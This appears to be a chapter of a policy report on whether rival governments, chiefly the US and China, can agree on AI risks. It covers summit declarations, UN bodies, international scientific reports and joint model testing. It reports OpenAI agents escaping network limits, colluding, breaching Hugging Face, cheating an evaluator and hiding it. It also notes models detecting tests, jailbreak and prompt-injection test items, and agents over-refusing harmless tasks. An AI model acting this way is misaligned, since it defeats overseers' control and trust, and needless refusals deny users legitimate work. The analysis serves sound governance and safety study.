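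The British government had almost the opposite complaint. It agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. A British minister gave the same explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. Britain signed other agreements at the same summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

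Neither government cited China's signature as a reason for not signing. Vance's speech showed clear distrust of Beijing, but it was mostly about regulation, much of it European.

### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later, the United States, China and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although China had sent almost nobody to the summit, which took place in the week of Chinese New Year and in a country that Beijing regards as a rival. By 24 February the declaration had the support of 91 countries and international organisations, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026).

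*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) gives the full text, which covers access to AI, skills, scientific research, energy use and economic growth. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in it. The passage closest to a warning says that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects" better. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, mostly to describe new platforms and guidelines that the governments agreed to "take note of". *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (Dawn, 2026) reports that critics considered the text too generic to protect the public.

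The United States still opposed international rules when it endorsed the declaration. The day before India released the text, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*). The simplest explanation for the change since Paris is that signing the new text meant agreeing to even less. China signed both declarations, so its signature does not seem to have determined the American decision either time.

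### At the United Nations

The United States and China each sponsored a non-binding resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly in 2024. Each country supported the other's, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus.

| | American resolution, March 2024 | Chinese resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development | International cooperation on building countries' capacity to use AI |
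| Main problem | AI without adequate safeguards, especially for human rights | Unequal access to AI |
| What it asks of governments | Develop rules for AI, and stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Help developing countries with skills, technology and infrastructure, and keep business conditions open and non-discriminatory |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Both the American and Chinese resolutions cover safety and help for developing countries, but the American one puts safety first and the Chinese one puts help for developing countries first. The Chinese resolution's call for non-discriminatory business conditions can serve as a criticism of American export controls, but Washington could support the wording because it did not mention chips or any particular country. Neither resolution contains an estimate of how likely or severe any danger is, so supporting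 both did not commit either government to a view of the risks.

The General Assembly later created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (CADE). The two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September in place of a declaration for governments to sign.

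The chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement, which *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (UN ODET) lists:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills divide countries, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, whenever they develop or use AI.
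- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to meet.

Catastrophic risk is not on this list, even though the Dialogue had a session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The day before the meeting, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, warned in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Global Issues, 2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In the same interview, the Estonian chair, Rein Tammsaar, described developing countries' fear that AI would leave them behind for good.

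Governments had shown the same priorities before the meeting. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is understandable, since most governments have no advanced AI developers to supervise and a great deal to lose if they can't use the technology.

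*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) argues that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the minimum they will all accept. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to produce common understandings on priorities.

Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI and economic opportunity in Washington in June. The next month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and no Western country joined.

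### One wording, several priorities

| Text | US | China | UK | Danger named | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Build a shared scientific understanding |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | Agreed | Absent | Agreed | Capabilities that threaten national security or public safety | Cooperate on tests before and after release |
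| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Signed | Absent | Signed | AI risks in general | Cooperate through safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Absent | Signed | Chemical and biological weapons; escape from human oversight | Propose risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused | Risks to the integrity of information | Follow general principles |
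| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | None | Take note of voluntary projects |
| Geneva chairs' summary, 2026 | Attended | Attended | Nothing to sign | Harm to children and human rights | None that binds governments |

The United States and China both signed the first declaration and the most recent one, but the latest omits the severe dangers described in the first. China did not sign the texts with the most detail about testing and thresholds. This pattern may mean that rivals can agree only on texts with little substance, but the summits also differed in other ways. Britain called its summit to discuss safety, while France and India wanted to discuss investment and access, and a new American president took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Any of these changes could have weakened the language about risk even if the United States and China had been on good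 terms.

Governments can also sign the same declaration for different reasons. The Bletchley declaration has passages on catastrophic harm and on helping developing countries, so each government could quote the part it preferred. "Safe" is especially ambiguous because the usual Chinese term, *anquan*, means both safety and security. A Chinese official who promises safe AI may mean AI that does not threaten public order as well as AI that stays under human control.

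Speeches often show priorities more clearly than declarations do. In Geneva, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, called for an inclusive, "secure, and reliable" AI future. *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (闫, 2026) also reports his view that countries should be able to choose AI products without taking sides, presumably a message to Washington. The American speaker, Katie Strickland, emphasised AI adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. Both speeches were consistent with the chairs' four areas of agreement, and neither speaker seems to have said much about the severe dangers that their governments had acknowledged at Bletchley.

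### What each country writes for itself

Domestic laws, standards and company policies should be better evidence of what a country worries about, because they don't need wording that a foreign government will accept. In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 such documents from the two countries. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted the contents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and judged how far the two countries overlapped on each risk and each approach to governance.

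A comparison of the subjects both sides mention found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern that AI systems are hard to understand and may be unreliable. These are reasonable subjects for a first conversation, and scientists could discuss them without revealing much. But two governments can both ask for transparency when one wants companies to be open with users and the other wants them to be open with officials. Counting shared topics also doesn't show whether the two sides think a danger is equally likely.

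The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation, published a bolder argument in July 2026. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (GCSP, 2026), an opinion article that first appeared in Forbes, identifies four dangers that worry governments with very different political systems:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
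- help with biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation of people on a large scale
- AI systems that their operators cannot predict or control.

The article also finds agreement on what to do. South Korean law, a Chinese technical standard and an American draft bill all single out models trained with around 10²⁶ or more calculations. Chinese and American documents both include testing before release and quick reporting of serious incidents, and the article proposes a common deadline of about 72 hours for these reports.

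This is better evidence of a shared view than the summit declarations, because companies must spend time and money to comply with a rule on testing or reporting. It also suggests that each country noticed the dangers for itself, which is when the shared-danger claim should work best. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report* now appear in Chinese AI law.

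However, the American half of the evidence is weaker than the article's title suggests. It consists mainly of a bill that Congress has not passed, laws in California and New York, and an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The article treats the order as a template for testing AI before release, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. It sets up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, and the only stated purpose is to identify which models the scheme covers.

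The article also selects examples that fit its argument, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues applied fixed categories to a set of documents. Agreement is weakest on loss of control, which the article calls the most debated of the four dangers and the hardest to define. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AGI. The two countries appear to recognise the same dangers but not to have compared estimates of any of them yet.

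### How much a signature proves

The Bletchley declaration shows that governments that distrust each other can agree on a statement about a danger. This refutes only the broadest version of the claim that trust must come first, which few people believe. The declaration left every government free to carry on as before, so it does little to answer George Chen's complaint that talks without trust would lack substance.

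Sceptics reply that states give up nothing by signing a vague text. By Kydd's test, a promise of more research is too easy to make to be informative. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi declaration during their war, and so did Israel and Iran, which had fought each other the previous summer. Signing such a text therefore does not require trust, and it is hard to see how it could create any. A session chair at the Global Dialogue made much the same point, saying that "trust cannot be declared through principles alone", according to a UN transcript.

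The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, which suggests that signing has consequences. Governments seem to expect opponents at home or partners abroad to quote their words back to them. If so, Washington and Beijing each made a small but real concession by accepting the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, though the next American administration could ignore it. Their acceptance would also be better evidence of a shared view than anything they endorsed in New Delhi.

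Declarations may depend on cooperation between the United States and China more than they encourage it. The participants whom Tanner and colleagues describe doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the two countries first worked together on something specific, such as how to respond when an incident involves a model whose weights anyone can download.

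## International scientific reports on AI

Two groups of scientists now write reports intended to give governments the shared understanding of AI risks they promised at Bletchley Park. Britain set up the group behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both review existing evidence. Governments have found it much easier to nominate experts than to accept what the experts write.

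### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The countries at Bletchley Park supported a report on the state of the science, and Britain, as host, asked Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out principles for the work. The writers are to summarise the scientific literature on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, and their process should be public except where governments need to protect classified information.

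The first mandate lasted a year. Britain then agreed with the other countries to keep providing the secretariat until they found a long-term international home for the report, according to the UK government (2025). A year later, Britain's AI Security Institute was still running the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. They drafted the text from existing research and sent early versions to outside specialists. They then sent a complete draft to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers used the comments they thought appropriate. Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for the report.

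The government-nominated advisers give only technical feedback and cannot veto a finding. Neither they nor the writers recommend policies. The advisers' one other task, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel, is to promote the findings in their own countries.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists both officials and academics as advisers, including France's national coordinator for AI and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom China nominated.

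When experts disagree, the writers describe the disagreement without resolving it. The 2025 edition, for example, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Advisers can also record their own objections. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recounts that Ireland's adviser did so in 2024, complaining that the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative".

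This saves the writers from negotiating each sentence with governments, which the IPCC's scientists must do for their summaries. But a government can quote whichever expert opinion suits it. American and Chinese officials could both cite the 2025 edition on loss of control and still disagree completely about how likely it is.

The report is also weaker evidence of agreement between American and Chinese scientists than the list of nominating countries suggests. Two professors at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, was one of the writers. Nearly all the other writers worked in North America or Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the draft, but no Chinese AI developer did. Chinese scientists therefore mostly commented on a text others had written, and the report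 carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual who took part.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |
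| Software tasks that AI agents could reliably complete | Some that took a programmer under 10 minutes | Some that took a programmer about half an hour |
| Countries that nominated advisers | 30 | 29 |
| United States | Nominated an adviser | Absent |
| China and Ukraine | Nominated advisers | Nominated advisers |
| Russia | Absent | Absent |

The report has a narrower scope than before, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. It also uses new research from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute to make its scenarios more specific. Even so, its summary describes very different futures as plausible. By 2030, progress in AI might stall, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

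The 2026 edition reported stronger evidence of danger. During 2025, several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The edition also cited more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. Testing had become less reliable because more models could distinguish tests from real use.

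American support for the report fell over the same period. Bengio confirmed in a February 2026 interview that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The panel's published membership fits this account. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update issued between the two editions, still listed 30 countries on the panel in November 2025.

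The American government does not seem to have explained its decision publicly. The Department of Commerce, which had been involved in the 2025 edition, did not reply when a journalist asked about the decision. It is more likely to reflect a general retreat from international bodies than officials' dislike of the report's content, because the United States was leaving many such bodies at the time, including the IPCC.

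Distrust of China explains the decision less well. American and Chinese advisers had both served on the panel for the 2025 edition, when relations between their governments were already poor, and China's role in the report did not grow noticeably before the United States withdrew its support.

Russia's absence is also weak evidence of how distrust affects cooperation, because Britain drew the panel from the countries it had invited to Bletchley Park, and Russia was not among them. Ukraine's adviser therefore never had to work with a Russian adviser.

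The American decision probably changed the report's content very little, since researchers at American universities were still among the writers and American companies still reviewed the draft. But a shared risk assessment requires governments to accept it as a basis for decisions, and the United States government, which leads the world's foremost AI power, did not accept the 2026 report on those terms.

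### The vote on the UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects. They do not prescribe policies, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI, which are among those that most worry rival governments.

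The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. At the same meeting, the United States requested a vote on an unrelated text and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. So it could also have forced a vote on the AI panel, but did not.

Six months later, the UN General Assembly voted on who would serve on the AI panel. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

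The American representative objected to the panel itself and did not criticise the candidates. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view, the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide "economic and strategic competition". The last point suggests that rivalry with China influenced the American position. But the objection would apply to a UN panel of any composition, so better relations with Beijing might not remove it.

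Ukraine, by contrast, supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a conflict of interest. Ukraine had been fighting a Russian invasion for four years, and its distrust of Moscow evidently affected its trust in a scientific body with a Russian nominee. Yet it abstained rather than voting against the list, and it joined a European Union statement that welcomed the panel.

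Britain voted for the list but asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Publishing such procedures is a sensible way to build trust in an assessing body, because governments that distrust some members' home countries can still judge whether the members followed their own rules.

China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, regretted that a vote had been called.

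### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office and a few days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, child safety and governance. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities.

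The panel also repeated the *International AI Safety Report*'s point that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. This repetition is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Governments that doubt Bengio's judgment can't treat the panel's work as an independent second opinion, although its other members could have resisted conclusions they disagreed with.

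Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported the findings without criticism in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) and quoted both co-chairs' warnings at length. State media would probably not have done this if Beijing objected strongly to the report. But Chinese officials could let the warnings appear without agreeing to act on them.

The panel's next annual report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

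### A common reading of one incident

On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief is a good test of whether rival governments can accept the same account of a danger, because the breach was recent and well documented, and governments had an obvious interest in understanding it.

Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access, communicated with each other when they were supposed to be kept separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, bases this account on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR, and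 wider research.

These sources gave the panel a great advantage over the scientists who discussed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak in 1988, when the Soviet government controlled all the evidence. Hugging Face had its own reasons to establish the facts, and METR worked for neither government. But the panel still depended on companies choosing to disclose what had happened. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems and the company had kept quiet, the panel would have had nothing to examine.

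The panel summarised two lessons in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The immediate one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not improving as fast as capabilities. The more serious one was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Stopping this incident therefore did not prove that people could keep control of more capable agents.

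The brief describes the danger in detail, but the panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen. It noted that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others dismiss such outcomes as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. A government would need to know the likelihood before deciding how much to spend on precautions. The panel made no recommendations, but it reviewed how people manage risks in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

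Even the panel's description of the breach was disputed. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that the breach took place but argue that the panel blamed the technology for a company's conduct. In their view, the system did what it was built to do. Its developers gave it a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, which led logically to harmful shortcuts. Tucker and colleagues want governments to hold the company liable, and they think this can be justified without a contested theory of catastrophe.

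Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explained that it used words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behavior, but it went on to describe agents as willingly making a sacrifice for their group. Tucker and colleagues reply that an agent's text reflects its training data and its prompt, so researchers should not read it as a record of intentions. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave the Security Council a similar warning about descriptions that make AI sound human.

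This is a fair criticism of some of the wording, but the two explanations of the breach are closer than they appear. When researchers call an AI system misaligned, they often mean what Tucker and colleagues describe, a system that pursues the goal its training rewarded, but in ways its developers did not want. The panel also named poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The real disagreement is about the future. Liability might be enough if companies could prevent such incidents with ordinary care, but it will not be if more capable agents can find their way around careful safeguards. We cannot tell which is true from one incident at a company that had neglected basic precautions.

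### How governments responded

The panel released the brief without final editing so that leaders could read it during the General Assembly's busiest week. President Trump addressed the Assembly the next day. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump used that phrase to dismiss international oversight of AI, and that he compared people who warn about AI to people who warned about global warming.

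On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, invited Bengio, Delangue and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to speak. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked governments to agree on a definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted quick and accurate reporting, and common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks.

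The governments disagreed about what should follow.

| Government | Position at the Security Council |
|---|---|
| France | Countries should write common rules within the UN and set up global governance of AI |
| Britain | Governments must make sure that AI is safe, that AI companies are transparent and that countries can deal with accidents |
| China | Countries should cooperate and give development and safety equal weight |
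| Russia | People must keep control of AI, but each state should decide how, and any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus |
| United States | Rapid progress in AI is no reason to pause |

This summary follows 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese report on the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the American speaker, Michael Kratsios, also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* adds that Kratsios wanted each country to improve its own ability to understand and use AI. On this view, each government would assess the risks itself.

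None of these accounts mentions a government that disputed the panel's description of the breach. The United States, which had voted against appointing the panel's members, rejected global governance but did not deny that American agents had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI had in any case admitted it. This lack of visible resistance is a modest success. Silence is much weaker than acceptance, because a diplomat who has decided to ignore a report has no need to argue with it.

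China's response is also hard to interpret. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) repeated the panel's conclusions, including its suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But the incident had embarrassed an American company, so Beijing could welcome the findings without harming its own interests.

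China was also less willing to accept limits than its support for the UN might suggest. Shortly before the Assembly met, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg notes that neither the United States nor China joined them. The two countries took opposite positions on global governance in their speeches, but both avoided a commitment that could have restricted their own developers.

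On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, which was further evidence that such incidents cross borders. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel the same week. The timing is weak evidence that the panel influenced the agreement, because the two governments had been discussing the channel before the brief appeared and had learned of the breach from OpenAI's disclosure in July.

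### Who should control the text

Before the UN panel existed, experts disagreed about how much influence governments should have over its reports. Governments find it harder to reject a report they helped to write, but they can also use their influence to weaken its findings.

Pouget and colleagues, drawing on a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the University of Oxford, concluded that no single report could do everything and recommended two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, with a permanent host outside the UN.

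Pouget and colleagues had several reasons for separating a report on risks from a broader report approved by governments. Many countries care more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most extreme risks, and would not support a report that covered only the risks. Yet a broad report that every government had to approve would take too long to keep up with the technology. The IPCC takes five to seven years for each round of reports. Pouget and colleagues also expected governments to disagree most about the likelihood of future scenarios, where the evidence leaves the most room for politics. They still valued the negotiations, because officials who negotiate a text learn about the subject and get to know each other.

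Choosing a host for the independent report was a weak point of the proposal. The network of AI safety institutes had the right expertise but consisted of a small group of friendly countries, and the OECD would have struggled to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was less politically contentious, but its funding was uncertain. Any host the United States was comfortable with was likely to exclude China, the other country whose participation mattered most.

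The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would try to approve each report by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds majority if necessary. Reports would note any dissent. This would prevent one country from blocking a report. But if the United States were outvoted, the UN would have an approved assessment of AI that the leading AI power had formally opposed.

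The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the UN negotiations over the panel. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented a group of 134 developing countries in the talks. Those countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Wealthier countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. Governments appoint the panel's members, but neither governments nor UN officials review or approve what the members write.

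| | Who controls the text | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists write it; governments approve the summary | Help to set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair and writers | Nominate advisers who comment on a draft |
| UN panel on AI | The panel's members | Appoint the members |
| Oxford proposal | Experts, with an advisory council | Approve by consensus or a two-thirds majority |

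The world therefore has two reports on AI, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but scientists control both. No report has findings that governments negotiated and approved.

Because the panel was independent, it could publish its brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It could not have done so if almost 200 governments had needed to agree on each line. American diplomats could also have used such a process to remove passages they disliked.

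The panel gained this speed by accepting less scrutiny. Oweke notes that briefs go through a less demanding scientific review than the annual reports. Governments had also failed to agree on detailed rules for the panel, and the vague resolution they adopted did not explain how the panel should settle its procedures. Britain asked the members to publish their procedures, but eight months later, in October, Tucker and colleagues still complained of the panel's "structural opacity". Outsiders do not know how the members handle disagreements, so they cannot tell whether all 40 supported the brief or whether a few wrote it and the others did not object.

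Independence from governments also does not guarantee independence from companies. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. A government that wanted to dismiss a finding about those firms, or about their Chinese competitors, could point to these members, just as Ukraine pointed to the Russian nominee.

The AI panel might obtain some government support for its reports without negotiating the text, as the UN's older scientific committee on atomic radiation does. Governments supply data to that committee and review its drafts, but do not approve them. The General Assembly then acknowledges the finished reports in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions. However, the committee was already reviewing fallout in 1958, when fallout was central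 to a dispute between the superpowers. A similar resolution on the AI panel's reports would at least show which governments were prepared to acknowledge them.

### Scientific agreement and government acceptance

Scientists nominated by governments that distrust each other have contributed to several substantial assessments of AI. This contradicts the claim that cooperation needs political trust first, at least as a claim about what scientists can write. Experts can check a published study or a company's disclosure without trusting the governments that nominated their colleagues.

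The claim that cooperation needs political trust first is stronger if it is about what governments will accept. In that case, rivals would send experts but not act on their findings, which is roughly what the United States and China have done with these reports. But distrust between the two governments does not seem to be the main reason. The United States rejected the UN panel because it did not want the UN to have a role in governing AI. Canada, Australia, South Korea and Norway, allies it trusts far more than it trusts China, all joined the European statement welcoming the panel.

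This record gives little support to the assessment-first claim. If joint work created trust, American commitment should have grown between the first and second editions of the safety report, but the United States withdrew its backing after a change of president. Advisers who worked together may well trust each other more, but the officials who decided whether to support the report did not come to share that trust.

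If the shared-danger claim is right, rivals will accept findings they can check about dangers they share. No government openly disputed the facts of the Hugging Face breach. This fits the claim, but the facts were unusually easy to accept because the company responsible had already admitted them. A serious incident at a Chinese laboratory would be a harder test, because Beijing would have to let the company disclose what had happened and the panel would need outside investigators whom both governments considered competent.

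## Joint testing and meetings between scientists

Testing AI models together takes more cooperation than reviewing published studies, which each scientist can read alone. The testers have to agree on what to ask a model, how to grade its answers and how much to tell each other afterwards. The AI safety institutes of ten governments have been learning to do this since 2024, but China's is not one of them. Chinese and Western scientists meet mainly through unofficial channels, where they have produced joint statements and research plans.

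### The institutes' network

The US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American and British institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names earlier that year.

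China had no comparable institute when the network began, and it has not joined since creating one.

The members have run three joint tests, mainly to find out how to test models together.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models working as agents |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading, a multilingual exam | Crime, privacy, copyright, tricks to defeat safeguards, cybersecurity | Fraud, leaks of private information, cybersecurity |
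| Languages | 14, in the exam only | 10 | 9 |
| A main result | Reading scores differed by up to 9 points between institutes | On average, 85% and 74% of the two models' answers were acceptable | In the fraud and leak tasks, two models behaved safely 46% and 23% of the time |

### Same model, different scores

In the 2024 test, American, British and Singaporean scientists gave the same mathematics problems to Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent, compared with 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to technical choices about how the software picked out the model's final answer and how much the model could write before it was cut off. After a correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

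The reading test included questions that the text did not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. If 80 had been the agreed threshold for a dangerous ability, only the American result would have exceeded it.

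The three teams explained the gap in the mathematics scores by showing each other their code and the model's full output. Rivals might refuse to share these and then suspect each other of rigging the test. In 1959, Soviet diplomats refused to consider American seismic data, partly because the instruments were different.

The members agreed on more of the method in advance for the February 2025 test. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe translating more than 6,000 prompts, some of which asked for help with crimes or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third AI model graded the answers, and people then graded them again. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against tricks.

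The AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15 percent of Telugu answers and 10.6 percent of Mandarin answers. It often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. Two governments could also grade the same answer differently and both be right under their own laws. For example, one prompt involved copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

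For the cybersecurity part of this test, France let its partners use an internal set of tasks that was not public. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on the instructions at the start made the results quicker to review.

### Testing agents

Agents were harder to test. In July 2025 the members gave two models simulated tools, such as email and bank transfers, and 156 tasks in each language. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a harmful instruction hidden in a file, or completed a harmless task safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of 33 to 57 percent for one model and 14 to 35 percent for the other, depending on the language.

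These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because the testers also failed agents for refusing harmless tasks and, in some cases, for being unable to use their tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Some translations also broke the tools, so an agent could score low because of a bad translation.

The results also come from a single run. If we treat the 156 tasks as a random sample, a pass rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

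Some agents noticed that the situation was not real. One invented personal data for a fake identity while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

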